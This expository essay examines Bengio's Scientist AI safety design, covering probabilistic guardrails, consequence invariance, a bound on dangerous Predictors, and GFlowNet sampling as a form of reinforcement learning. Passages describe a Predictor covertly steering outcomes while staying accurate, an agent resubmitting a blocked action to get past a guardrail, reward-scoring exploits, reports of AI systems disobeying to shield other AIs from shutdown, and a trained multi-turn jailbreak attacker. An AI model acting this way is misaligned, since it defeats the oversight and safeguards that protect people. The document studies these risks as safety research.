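A guardrail that relied on one random draw would also be vulnerable to repeated attempts. In the four-theory example, it would let the dangerous action through 70% of the time, so an agent allowed to submit the action twice, with a fresh draw each time, would have a 91% chance of succeeding at least once.

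Random sampling is a practical way to cover theories that nobody can list, but the safety argument would hold equally well for another method with the same coverage. Bengio accepts this in the February 2024 post, where he defends the Bayesian approach "or any other that accounts for the uncertainty" about explanations and grants that older sampling methods could in principle work.

The 2024 bounds are even further from random sampling, since they depend on finding the theory that maximizes some quantity. In February 2024, Bengio suggested making this search efficient by sampling theories on the assumption that the action does cause harm, so that theories predicting harm are drawn more often. In his August post on the bounds, he suggested sampling at a low or gradually falling temperature, a standard optimization technique that makes the sampler work as an optimizer by concentrating the draws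 on the highest-scoring candidates.

This is optimization over theories, though, and it mostly errs on the safe side. If the search goes too far, it finds an absurdly pessimistic theory, and the guardrail blocks something harmless. But Bengio and colleagues warn that if someone asks the system for action plans, "sampling high-probability plans might mimic reward maximization" and bring back the same dangers. To protect against this, they propose a guardrail and hypothetical questions, in which the AI's answer has no effect on the world, rather than relying on the randomness of the sampling.

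### When the true theory has little weight

Averaging protects against harm only if the theories that predict it have enough combined probability. Suppose a hundred theories are equally plausible, and one predicts that an action will certainly kill people while the rest predict no deaths. The average chance of death is 1%, so a guardrail with a limit of 5% lets the action through, even though people will die if that one theory is true. Bengio acknowledged in 2023 that the correct theory might be "alone in its gang", which would make the average very low. He proposed searching the plausible theories for one that predicts catastrophe, which is the idea behind the 2024 bounds.

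The average may still be correct in such a case. If the evidence leaves a 1% chance of death, then 1% is the right estimate, and a limit that accepts it is too high. In the revised version of his *AI Scientists* post, Bengio calls for a "tiny" threshold for major harm. A limit of 0.5% would block the action, along with every other action that a theory of similar weight predicts would be deadly. Setting the limit therefore requires deciding how much usefulness to give up for safety, which posterior probabilities alone cannot settle.

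Searching for the worst plausible theory can miss a danger when the theories predicting it are split into many similar versions, each with little probability. Suppose theories predicting harm hold 30% of the probability, divided among a thousand versions with 0.03% each, and a single reassuring theory holds the other 70%. With α at 1%, the search discards all thousand versions and finds no danger. The average still counts them and puts the chance of harm at up to 30%. How finely a language divides up similar theories can therefore change the result of the search, but not the average.

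A worse problem is that the true theory may have little weight because the data are misleading, the prior is unsuitable or the sampler has missed it. Neither the average nor the search is then reliable. In February 2024, Bengio was much less worried about the opposite error, treating a bad theory as plausible, because the system would still check the correct theory as well.

Later versions of the proposal give this argument less prominence. In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio called "non-agentic" the crucial word in his plan and mentioned uncertainty between theories only briefly. The 2026 design keeps the posterior as its target and defines overconfidence as a failure of "epistemic caution", which occurs when the Predictor is nearly certain and the posterior is not. An example is the Predictor putting the chance of harm below 5% when the posterior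 puts it above 10%. Bengio and colleagues prove that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training, assuming the Predictor's answers approach the posterior.

The definition compares the Predictor's answers, however it arrives at them, with the posterior rather than with the truth. If the posterior gives a deadly action a 1% chance of harm, a Predictor that answers 1% is perfectly cautious by this standard. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to reflect the hazards that matter.

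## The view that safety comes from having no stake in outcomes

A Predictor that matches the posterior can still miss a hazard, because the posterior itself may be wrong. In the 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues accept this kind of error and focus on a different kind, in which a Predictor skews its answers to bring about some outcome. They argue that a network with no stake in the consequences of its answers has no reason to mislead anyone. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical account of the design, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) compare such a network to the laws of physics, since gravity pulls an apple down the same way whoever is asleep under the tree.

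### Three pillars of agency

The argument goes back to the 2025 design, in which Bengio and colleagues break agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, may be very intelligent but have no affordances. Goal-directedness is the capacity to have preferences about how the world turns out and act on them.

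Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI needs intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness to escape human control in the ways they fear, so removing one should be enough. They remove goal-directedness and also restrict affordances, so the system can only report probabilities. They do both because agency comes in degrees and either safeguard might be incomplete.

In the Scientist AI proposal, a system is goal-directed if it breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome to another when nothing else distinguishes them. A chess program prefers winning to losing. An image classifier trained with the standard log-likelihood loss has no such preference, but it acquires one if its designers give mistakes about one class double weight. A language model that only models human text is not goal-directed either. A prompt that describes a goal can still make it behave as if it were, because it continues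 the text as a person with that goal might.

A system that only reports probabilities can still influence the people who read them. The 2025 design is therefore also meant to leave the system no choice about what to report. If several answers satisfied the training objective equally well, a process inside the network could choose among them based on their effects without raising the training loss.

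Bayes' rule allows only one answer to a question unless the question's condition has probability zero. An example is the chance of a leak if a reactor is both running and shut down. The conditional probability is then 0/0, and any number fits. Bengio and colleagues want the system to reject such questions. Their hypothetical questions, which assume that nobody reads the output, can have the same problem if the training data contradicts that assumption.

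Averaging meets this demand for a single answer better than random draws do. A correctly trained sampler has only one right distribution, but nobody can tell from a single draw whether chance or a hidden preference selected it. If the system reports an average instead, any departure from the right number is an error.

### From contextualized data to a guarded answer

The 2026 pipeline starts with the training data. People write to persuade, to sell and to get their way, and a network that imitates their writing may also pick up these aims. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said he suspected that imitation had led some AI systems to disobey instructions in order to protect other AIs from being shut down. Protecting others of one's kind is a human trait, and he could not see how it would help an AI earn reward.

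Contextualization is meant to prevent this by sorting every record into one of two forms. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements go into factual syntax. Almost everything else becomes a communication act, which records who said something, where and when. If the internet filled up with pages claiming that the Earth is flat, a contextualized dataset would gain many facts about people who make that claim but none about the shape of the Earth. Bengio called this step a "truthification pipeline" in an earlier version of the argument, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025).

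Very few records about history or psychology would qualify as facts, so a network might never learn to use factual syntax in those subjects. To address this, Bengio and colleagues require that whenever a training record has someone claiming X, the system includes "X is true" among the unobserved statements it considers as explanations. The Predictor then has to give X itself a probability, alongside other explanations such as the speaker's motives. If a single fact explains thousands of papers, measurements and remarks, that also counts in its favor.

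Bengio and colleagues assume that the network will interpret factual syntax as intended, and they want to test this assumption. They have specified what contextualization must achieve but have not yet supplied a finished algorithm for it. They also plan to train the Predictor from scratch, because a Predictor built from an existing language model would retain that model's imitation of people.

The Predictor, written Q, receives a context x and a statement y and returns a number, Q(y | x). It has no memory between queries, which makes it harder for it to carry out a plan across many answers. The Explainer's statements help with difficult questions, much as a proof sketch helps a mathematician judge a conjecture.

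In the four-theory example, the Explainer might propose "this action involves a mechanism that could do serious harm", which is true only under C and D. A perfect Predictor would give that statement a probability of 30%. It would put the chance of harm at 63.3% if the statement is true and 1% if it is false. The average is

0.30 × 63.3% + 0.70 × 1% = 19.7%

which is the same as the average over all four theories. With many statements, the system draws truth values at random, using the Predictor's probabilities, and averages the results.

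The 2026 design still uses sampling only in the Explainer's choice of statements and in the averaging. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to make computation more efficient. The safety theorem applies to the Predictor's final numbers, whether they come from an average or from a single step of the network.

According to Fornasiere and colleagues, the Explainer, which generates statements, doesn't need to be trustworthy as long as the Predictor, which estimates probabilities, is neutral. If the Explainer proposed "theory A is true" instead, a perfect Predictor would give 0.40 × 1% + 0.60 × 32.2%, which is again 19.7%. The choice of statement can't change the answer if the Predictor's probabilities are all consistent with one another. But a real Predictor will be somewhat inconsistent, so an Explainer that kept proposing reassuring statements could lower the Predictor's estimates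 of harm.

The Scaffold finally decides whether to release the number. It asks the Predictor for the probability of a harmful event H, chosen by the designers, if it releases the answer q, and for the probability of H if it withholds it. The Guardrail compares the two as log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if

logit Q(H | release q) − logit Q(H | withhold) ≥ α

where α is a threshold that the designers set. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor's answer is 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system returns "noprediction". If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing it would multiply the odds by about 42, a rise of 3.7 in log-odds. If the chance were already 29%, the rise would be only 0.05, and a guardrail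 with a threshold of 0.1 would release the answer. The rule measures only the harm that an answer adds.

The complete system therefore takes consequences into account in the Scaffold, under rules that people can read and audit. When several predictions would each come true if released, the same kind of rules govern the choice among them. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) also places this choice in the Scaffold rather than the Predictor.

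### Consequence invariance

A forecaster can make a prediction come true by influencing the outcome. In another of LawZero's examples, a footballer playing for Brazil at the World Cup predicts that Brazil will lose and then deliberately plays badly. A training method that scored released predictions against what happened next would reward this behavior.

In the 2026 design, the training loss, the rule for updating the network and the choice of which saved version to keep may not depend on the effects of the network's answers. Training uses a fixed dataset. A record of what happened after an answer was released can enter the data for a later training run, but only as an ordinary observation.

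The Predictor still has to learn about consequences, since the Guardrail uses its forecasts of them. It learns about them through hypothetical questions of the form "if the released answer were 0.6, what would happen?", and the correct response is whatever the posterior gives. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to ensure the network evaluates these hypotheticals accurately.

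Bengio and colleagues turn the idea into a mathematical definition. Let Ω be the set of all possible complete histories of the world, past and future. A consequence shuffle σ is a reversible rearrangement of these histories that meets two conditions:

- It leaves everything in the past unchanged. The past here includes the training data and anything that could have caused them.
- It preserves the prior, so that P₀(σE) = P₀(E) for every event E, where σE is the event that E becomes after the rearrangement.

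Swapping heads and tails for a fair coin that someone will toss tomorrow is a simple shuffle. If the past already determines a future event, such as an eclipse, no shuffle can move it. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every shuffle σ and every pair of queries that σ relates,

Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x)

An invariant Predictor has to treat two futures alike whenever the past and the prior give no reason to distinguish them. This condition makes the earlier definition of a goal as a broken symmetry precise. A training objective is invariant if it gives the same score to a Predictor and its shuffled version. A training process is invariant if shuffling the Predictor both before and after an update leaves the probability of that update unchanged.

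The exact posterior has this property, and the proof is short. Write Pₙ for the posterior and D for the data. By the definition of conditional probability,

Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σx and σy and D) / P₀(σx and D)

The data lie in the past, so σD = D. The numerator is therefore the prior probability of the shuffled version of "x and y and D", and the denominator is that of the shuffled version of "x and D". Shuffling doesn't change prior probabilities, so the fraction equals

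P₀(x and y and D) / P₀(x and D) = Pₙ(y | x)

The proof applies to the posterior however a system computes it, and doesn't depend on random sampling. Consequence invariance is also a weaker property than accuracy, since a Predictor that answers 50% to every question has it but is useless.

A trained network will almost certainly break the symmetry somewhere, because its errors won't be perfectly even. Bengio and colleagues therefore require only the objective and the training process to be invariant. They argue that this excludes rewards for preferred outcomes. Suppose two Predictors are equally accurate, and an objective ranks the first higher only because its answers tend to bring about one of two equally probable futures. Swapping the two futures would reverse the ranking, but an invariant objective has to keep it the same. It is still an open question whether the formal condition matches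 the ban on feedback from consequences in all other cases, and outsiders would find it hard to check either one by watching the finished system.

### A random walk that predictions can steer

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the definition with a marker that starts at 0 on a number line and moves one place left or right at each step. The deployed prediction affects which way the marker moves. If the Predictor gives a probability between 25% and 75% for a step to the right, that becomes the true probability. Predictions below 25% have the same effect as 25%, and predictions above 75% have the same effect as 75%.

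Any prediction in that range therefore becomes correct once the system releases it. A Predictor with the goal of moving the marker to +10 could answer 75% whenever the marker was to the left of +10 and 25% whenever it was to the right. These answers would steer the marker towards +10 and would all be correct, so testing the Predictor's accuracy would not reveal its goal.

Consequence invariance rules out this strategy. Consider the shuffle that swaps left and right by reversing all future random noise and replacing every deployed prediction q with 1 − q. It preserves the prior if, as the example assumes, the prior treats all possible predictions as equally likely. An invariant Predictor must then satisfy

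Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z)

at every position z. If b(z) = Q(right | z) − ½ is its bias to the right, this means b(−z) = −b(z). To steer towards +10, the Predictor needs a bias of +0.25 at both +5 and −5. But a bias of +0.25 at +5 forces a bias of −0.25 at −5, which pushes the marker away from the target. The Predictor could still push towards +10 from one side of zero, but only if it pushed equally hard towards −10 from the other.

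Bengio and colleagues acknowledge one limit: a Predictor could still steer the marker back to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image and the necessary biases, −0.25 on the right and +0.25 on the left, satisfy the equation. They prevent this in a variant of the example by placing the marker at a random starting point on a ring, where no position is special.

The other limit is harder to remove. Protection against steering towards an outcome depends on how many shuffles turn it into a different outcome that the system's language can also describe, and Bengio and colleagues have not analyzed this. Real outcomes seldom have a counterpart that is equally probable and otherwise similar. A world in which an AI has escaped human control may have none, and the symmetry would then offer little protection.

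### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Neither a randomly initialized network nor the posterior that training aims for has coherent goals. The remaining worry is the networks in between, which are capable but still imperfect. The main safety theorem of the 2026 design bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous one.

For a harmful event H, a Predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind its own Guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with never answering. A_safe covers the whole deployment, while α applies to each answer. The definition uses the posterior's probabilities.

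The theorem sorts Predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. It then uses two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when networks are initialized at random, before training.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases that fraction within a band.

The theorem states that at every step t of training,

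probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To prove it, write ν_t(B) for the probability that the Predictor is in band B at step t. The total probability of a dangerous Predictor is the sum over bands of

ν_t(dangerous | B) × ν_t(B)

By the definition of C_bad, the first factor is at most C_bad times the fraction of dangerous Predictors in band B before training, and that fraction is at most R_shell. Each term is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell × ν_t(B). The probabilities ν_t(B) add up to one, so the sum of the terms is at most C_bad × R_shell.

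Suppose that in every loss band at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous, and that training multiplies this fraction by no more than 1,000. The chance of a dangerous Predictor is then at most one in a million. This bound holds even if training moves all the probability from high-loss bands to low-loss ones, because the limit on the fraction applies in every band. The guarantee for a quantilizer has the same form: its expected harm is at most a fixed multiple of the expected harm under the base distribution.

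The algebra is simple, and the theorem's significance depends on the two numbers. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, which doesn't guarantee that it is small enough to be useful. Consequence invariance is a reason to expect a small value, since training has no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors.

For readers who doubt this, Bengio and colleagues offer a weaker result that does not require C_bad. With unlimited computing, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so deploying it with a Guardrail becomes as safe as deploying the posterior with one. This result does not guarantee safety during training, and it assumes that the posterior is safe with its own Guardrail.

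That assumption is substantial, because small risks can accumulate. Suppose each of 100 released answers raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.1, just under the Guardrail's threshold, and the effects add up. The total rise of 10 multiplies the odds by about 22,000, which turns a one-in-a-million chance of disaster into a chance of about 2%. The main theorem does not remove the problem either. If the posterior were itself dangerous, Predictors close to it would probably be dangerous too, and R_shell could be close to 1. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting a total risk budget and dividing it among the answers, but leave the details to later work.

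### Errors that have to line up

The argument that R_shell is small depends on the kind of harm. Bengio and colleagues consider harms that need many wrong judgments, all in the same direction. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually damages many users who were healthy at the start. Suppose this takes 100 critical messages to each of 100 users, and the guardrail has to misjudge all 10,000 of them as safe. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make them all is

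(10⁻²)^10,000 = 10^−20,000

Bengio and colleagues give this figure only as an illustration. Its size comes almost entirely from assuming that the errors are independent, an assumption the theorem doesn't make. If one flaw, such as a tendency to underrate the danger of flattery, caused all 10,000 errors, the fraction would be 1%. If ten independent flaws each caused a tenth of the errors, it would be 10⁻²⁰. The errors could be strongly correlated, because neural networks tend to treat similar inputs alike and the critical messages in this example would probably resemble one another.

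An appendix models errors geometrically instead of treating them as independent. Each Predictor in a band is a point on a sphere centered on the posterior, in a very large number of dimensions, d. The Predictors are all equally far from the posterior, and each one's direction shows where its errors lie. Only m of the dimensions matter for the harm. If all directions are equally likely, the average share of squared error in those dimensions is m/d, and a much larger share is extremely improbable. With a million dimensions, 10,000 of them relevant, the average share is 1%. By the appendix's formula, the chance that the share reaches 2% is below 10^−850.

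This argument depends on errors having no preferred direction. Bengio and colleagues warn that the advantage could disappear if the harmful errors lie along directions in which a network can change a lot with little effect on its loss. They therefore add terms for uneven initialization, for the number of error patterns that could cause the harm, and for the chance that training accidentally makes the harm more likely. They expect these terms to grow with m and not with d, but they have not measured them.

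Experiments could show that R_shell is too large, for instance if researchers found many dangerous Predictors in one band. Finding none would prove much less, because if one Predictor in a hundred million were dangerous, a random search of a million would have only a 1% chance of finding one. Random initialization would also almost never produce a network with a loss as low as a trained network's, so the bands that matter most are the hardest to sample.

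In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described the guarantee as protection against anything that a randomly initialized network could achieve only with incredible luck. This guarantee is strong against a long and intricate plot but much weaker against a harm that needs only one mistake. In LawZero's toxin example, a single wrongly released answer might be enough, and if 1% of Predictors would make that error, R_shell could be about 1%.

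### What lies outside the guarantee

Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes from their theorem, describing them as uncoordinated errors caused by too little data or computing power. For example, a Predictor with no hidden aim might still misjudge a drug's side effects. The researchers rely on wide safety margins and on withholding uncertain answers to limit such errors, but the theorem includes neither measure.

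The guarantee also doesn't cover misuse. Someone could remove the Guardrail, or use accurate answers to design a weapon. LawZero says the training produces "neither sycophant nor schemer", but it doesn't give the Predictor moral values. The Predictor can estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle without giving the principle any weight.

The safety argument also does not cover hazards that the data do not reveal. The training target and the definition of a dangerous Predictor both use the posterior, so a hazard that the posterior misses would not show up in either. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the posterior towards harm.

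Finally, the theorem doesn't cover agents built on top of the Predictor. Outer code could use the Predictor to find which of many actions is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, add the result to the next query and repeat. The combined system would pursue the goal even if every answer were honest. The 2026 paper leaves the safety of such agents to future work. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his next step is to design such an agent with similar guarantees, by training its action-choosing part and its guardrail together so that the action-choosing part doesn't exploit the guardrail's errors.

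## The view that proportional sampling is still optimization

Bengio and colleagues base part of their case for sampling theories on the contrast between matching a reward and maximizing it. But mathematically, a sampler that matches a reward also maximizes the average log reward plus a bonus for variety. On this view, drawing theories from the posterior is still optimization, though a gentler kind.

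### Reward plus a bonus for variety

The bonus is entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. For a distribution p over objects x, the entropy is

−Σ p(x) × log p(x)

where log is the natural logarithm. If one object has all the probability, the entropy is zero. Over four objects it is highest, at log 4 or about 1.39, when each has a 25% chance.

Suppose someone looks for the distribution that maximizes the average log reward plus the entropy:

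J(p) = Σ p(x) × log R(x) − Σ p(x) × log p(x)

Let Z be the sum of all the rewards, and let p*(x) = R(x) / Z be the distribution proportional to reward. Then log R(x) = log Z + log p*(x), and substituting this into J gives

J(p) = log Z − Σ p(x) × log ( p(x) / p*(x) )

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from p*, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two are identical. Since log Z is a constant, J reaches its maximum exactly when p equals p*.

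The four-theory example, with rewards of 8, 6, 4 and 2, shows the trade-off:

| Way of choosing a theory | Average log reward | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 2.08 | 0 | 2.08 |
| Each theory 25% of the time | 1.49 | 1.39 | 2.87 |
| In proportion to reward | 1.72 | 1.28 | 3.00 |

Proportional sampling has the highest total of reward and bonus, log 20. Always choosing A earns the most reward but no bonus, and choosing every option with equal probability earns the largest bonus but the least reward of the three.

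In physics, p* is known as the Boltzmann distribution, which describes how often a system at a fixed temperature is in each of its possible states. A state's probability is proportional to exp(−energy / temperature), which equals R when the temperature is 1 and the energy is −log R.

If J used R instead of log R, the best distribution would be proportional to exp(R), and A would come up in 86.5% of draws instead of 40%.

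### The same result for theories

For a theory H, the reward is the prior times the likelihood, so the log reward is the log prior plus the log likelihood. Combining the log prior with the entropy turns the objective into

J(q) = Σ q(H) × log P(D | H) − KL(q ‖ prior)

where q is any distribution over theories. The first term measures how well theories drawn from q fit the data on average. The second is a charge for moving away from the prior. By the same argument as before, J is highest when q is the posterior, and its maximum is log P(D), the logarithm of the denominator in Bayes' rule.

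If two theories each have a prior probability of 50%, and their likelihoods are 0.8 and 0.2, their posterior probabilities are 80% and 20%. Committing to the first theory gives J = −0.92, because the better fit comes with a penalty of 0.69. Keeping the prior and ignoring the data also gives −0.92. The posterior does better than either, with J = −0.69.

Statisticians use this fact in variational inference, which searches for a good approximation to the posterior by raising J. Posterior sampling most clearly resembles mild optimization in this respect, because the distribution moves from the prior toward theories that fit the data better, but only as far as the gain in fit outweighs the penalty for moving away from the prior. Developers often fine-tune language models with an objective of the same form, which rewards good answers and penalizes drift from the model's original behavior.

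### Flow networks as reinforcement learning

A GFlowNet builds an object through a series of choices, much as a reinforcement learning agent takes a series of actions. According to *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (2026), the method's inventors first proposed it as a "diversity-seeking reinforcement learning algorithm".

In entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, the agent receives a bonus at every step for the entropy of its choice. Over a complete route, these bonuses add up on average to the entropy of the distribution over routes. The derivation above therefore applies to routes, and the best policy takes each route with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. If the only reward is log R(x), given when the agent finishes object x, the probability of each route to x is proportional to R(x).

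Weighting routes this way brings back the bias toward objects with many routes. Suppose X and Y both have a reward of 1, but one route leads to X and two lead to Y, because Y has two parts that the agent can add in either order. The three routes have equal weight, so the agent builds Y two times in three. *Reinforced sequential Monte Carlo for amortised sampling* (2025) calls this the "double-counting problem". Because of it, the inventors of GFlowNets concluded that the two methods were equivalent only in trees, where each object has one route.

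Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues (2023) showed in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* that correcting the reward is enough to remove the bias. For each step from s to s′, the agent also receives log P_B(s | s′), the logarithm of the backward probability used in the trajectory balance loss. Every backward probability on the route to X is 1, so the correction there is zero. Each route to Y includes one backward probability of 1/2, so the correction subtracts log 2, or about 0.69, from the reward. This reduces the weight of each route to Y to 1/2 and leaves the route to X at 1, so the agent reaches X and Y equally often.

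The correction works for any number of routes because, as in the trajectory balance loss, the backward probabilities of all the routes to an object sum to one.

Tiapkin and colleagues proved that, with this correction and the entropy bonus at full weight, the best reinforcement learning policy is the GFlowNet's policy. The value of a state, meaning the reward and bonuses the agent can expect from there on, is the logarithm of the flow through that state. At the start, this value is log Z. If a policy's expected total is 0.1 below log Z, the KL divergence between the objects it produces and the target distribution is at most 0.1, so getting closer to the maximum means sampling more accurately.

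Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, extended the result in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (2024) to rewards that arrive partway through construction and to other weights on the entropy bonus. They described GFlowNets and this kind of reinforcement learning as "one and the same", apart from the reward correction. They also proved that the trajectory balance loss is equivalent to path consistency learning, a 2017 reinforcement learning method, when that method uses the corrected reward.

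Because of the equivalence, existing reinforcement learning algorithms can be used to train these samplers. Tiapkin and colleagues did this with an algorithm called Munchausen DQN. On artificial grids, it approached the target distribution faster than three GFlowNet losses did when all four methods used the same fixed backward probabilities. In a search for drug-like molecules, it found a larger number of distinct groups of high-scoring molecules than samplers trained with the GFlowNet losses. *Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026) presents the equivalence as established background.

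The training objective for a proportional sampler differs only slightly from a maximizer's. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* adapts PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used on language models, to train GFlowNets with an entropy bonus and backward-probability rewards. Without these two terms, the best policy under PPO is to produce only the highest-scoring object.

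### Language models that match rewards

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models reason better when they match rewards than when they maximize them. The target probability of an answer y has the form of the original model's probability of y multiplied by exp(β × r(y)), as in the later GFlowRL method. *FlowRL* sets β to 15. According to the paper's analysis, this training raises the score, the entropy and the answer's log probability under the original model together.

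If r were 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this target would multiply the odds of a correct answer by e^15, or about 3.3 million. Nearly all the probability would go to correct answers, as it would under reward maximization. But correct answers would keep their relative probabilities from the original model, whereas a pure maximizer could put all its probability on any one of them. FlowRL's actual loss also adjusts for answer length and compares each score with those of other answers, so the exact factor differs.

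Zhu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, to solve math problems. FlowRL sampled eight answers for each problem. They compared FlowRL with three reward-maximizing methods, PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE++, using the same learning rate, batch size and number of training steps. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Training method | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
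|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 22.7% |
| REINFORCE++ | 31.5% | 27.1% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 38.3% |
| PPO | 32.0% | 43.3% |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 48.4% |

FlowRL had the best average at both model sizes, but not the best score on every benchmark. On AMC 2023, a set of competition problems, the smaller model scored 54.5% with FlowRL and 66.7% with REINFORCE++. On a set of olympiad problems, the larger model scored 51.8% with FlowRL and 37.9% with PPO. In a separate programming experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model reached a rating of 1,549 on the competition site Codeforces with FlowRL and 1,403 with PPO.

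Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged how varied the answers were and gave FlowRL nearly twice PPO's score. In one geometry problem, the model that Zhu and colleagues trained with GRPO applied the same inequality three times, got stuck in a loop and failed. The FlowRL model assumed that two sides of a box were equal, derived a cubic equation and solved it.

These results support matching as a way to get varied and accurate answers, but they are weaker evidence that the model learned the target proportions. The researchers tested every model with settings that favor its more likely answers, so even a model that had learned the proportions exactly would not have produced answers in those proportions. Since random noise worked as well as FlowRL's estimate of Z, the gains probably do not depend on accurate normalization.

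Liu and colleagues traced severe instability to this estimate. A logged run of 421 steps had 55 extremely large updates. Their successor method, GFlowRL, had none. It raised a 14-billion-parameter model's Codeforces rating to 2,048, which was 144 points higher than FlowRL's.

Liu and colleagues also used GFlowRL to train an attacker, a model that tries to talk other language models into complying with harmful requests. On average, its first attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time on one benchmark and 79.5% on another, beating the previous best method for attacks that unfold over several messages. The researchers were testing the safety of language models, but their results show that a method designed to match rewards can produce an effective adversary when the reward is for defeating another model's safeguards.

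Two other papers also link sampling to reinforcement learning. *PowerFlow* (2026) starts from the KL divergence between a language model and a target distribution, and uses the trajectory balance loss as a practical way to reduce it. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) starts from ordinary reinforcement learning. It cites Sinha, Elango and Liu's explanation that a maximizer loses variety because training reinforces an outcome more strongly if the model already produces it often, so early differences in frequency grow. The method rescales rewards so that the learner samples outcomes in proportion to their original rewards.

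### What a critic could conclude

A critic of Scientist AI could use the results of Tiapkin, Deleu, Zhu and their colleagues to argue that proportional sampling offers less protection than its contrast with maximization suggests. The researchers did not themselves apply these results to the safety of Scientist AI.

In the 2025 design, Bengio and colleagues call a GFlowNet a "stochastic policy", a term from reinforcement learning (RL). They also expect that training a system from scratch on the Bayesian objective would eliminate "the risks arising from RL". But if a GFlowNet supplied the theories, its training would be a form of RL, so those risks could disappear only because of what the reward measures.

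The entropy bonus limits extreme choices, but how much depends on the scale of the rewards. Suppose there are a million ordinary plans with a reward of 1 each, and one plan that exploits a flaw in the scoring to get a reward of 1,000. A maximizer always chooses the exploit, while a proportional sampler chooses it about once in a thousand draws. If the exploit's reward were a billion, the sampler would choose it 99.9% of the time. The attacker trained with GFlowRL shows that such samplers can be effective at harmful tasks.

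Theories could have a similar problem, because a neural network would estimate the rewards of broad theories. Suppose an error gave a nonsensical fifth theory a score of 80, while the four original theories' scores total 20. The sampler would draw the nonsensical theory 80% of the time. If it predicted no harm, the average chance of harm would drop from 19.7% to 3.9%, and the guardrail with a 5% limit would let the action through. Training that searches for high-scoring theories can also find mistakes in the scoring, even if no one has given the system a goal in the world.

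### Fit to fixed data

The natural reply is that the equivalence is only one of mathematical form, since any distribution maximizes some objective of this kind. A fair die has the greatest possible entropy for six outcomes, and a gas at a fixed temperature follows the Boltzmann distribution, but neither has goals. A system therefore isn't an agent just because its distribution solves a maximization problem.

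Finding the right probabilities doesn't even require maximizing anything. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) points out that the entropy-regularized objective differs from the standard one in reinforcement learning. It instead connects GFlowNets to standard reinforcement learning through policy evaluation, which measures how well a given policy does without improving it. In the tree of four theories, a policy that makes every choice by flipping a fair coin earns an average reward of 7 after taking the branch to A and B, and 3 after taking the branch to C and D. These averages are in the same ratio as the flows, 14 to 6, so they give the correct probabilities for the first choice. Trees that branch unevenly need an adjustment, but the policy under evaluation still chooses at random.

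For a sampler of theories, the "actions" are additions to an unfinished theory, and the "environment" is the set of theories it could build. Because researchers have already collected the data, events in the world after training cannot change the reward. By contrast, an agent rewarded for persuading people or winning a game can earn more by changing what others do.

Consequence invariance likewise allows some methods that have the mathematical form of reinforcement learning, but it bans feedback from consequences. To satisfy this ban, Bengio and colleagues suggest splitting the training objective into two parts. One would train the network's explanations of past data, and the other would train its predictions about the future using those explanations. They would prevent the second part from changing the explanations, so the system could not come to favor a theory because of what that theory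 implies about the future.

This addresses the objection that a posterior sampler must be an agent because its training is a form of reinforcement learning. It does not address the worry about errors in the score, which applies even if the sampler has no preferences about the world. It also does not apply to plans, because their rewards usually depend on their effects.

The reply also makes sampling less important to the claim that the system has no goals. A network that always returned the most probable theory would be maximizing its fit to the same fixed data. It would be overconfident, but it would have no more incentive to bring about a particular outcome than a sampler would. A sampler whose reward depended on getting actions approved would have such an incentive, even if its proposals were varied. Sampling can therefore keep theories C and D in the calculation, but the absence of goals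 has to come from the reward and the rest of the training.

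## How temperature and data turn a sampler into a maximizer

A GFlowNet that samples theories in proportion to their reward gives C and D 30% of its draws. Raising the rewards to a higher power, or adding more data, can eliminate almost all of that share. The network would still be a sampler, and its training loss could still be zero, but it would answer almost like a system that always chooses A.

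### From equal chances to the single best theory

A sampler with an adjustable exponent draws an object x with probability

P(x) = R(x)^β / Σ R(x′)^β

where the sum runs over all objects x′. The exponent β is the inverse temperature, a name from physics, where a system settles into its lowest-energy states as it cools. Proportional sampling is the case β = 1.

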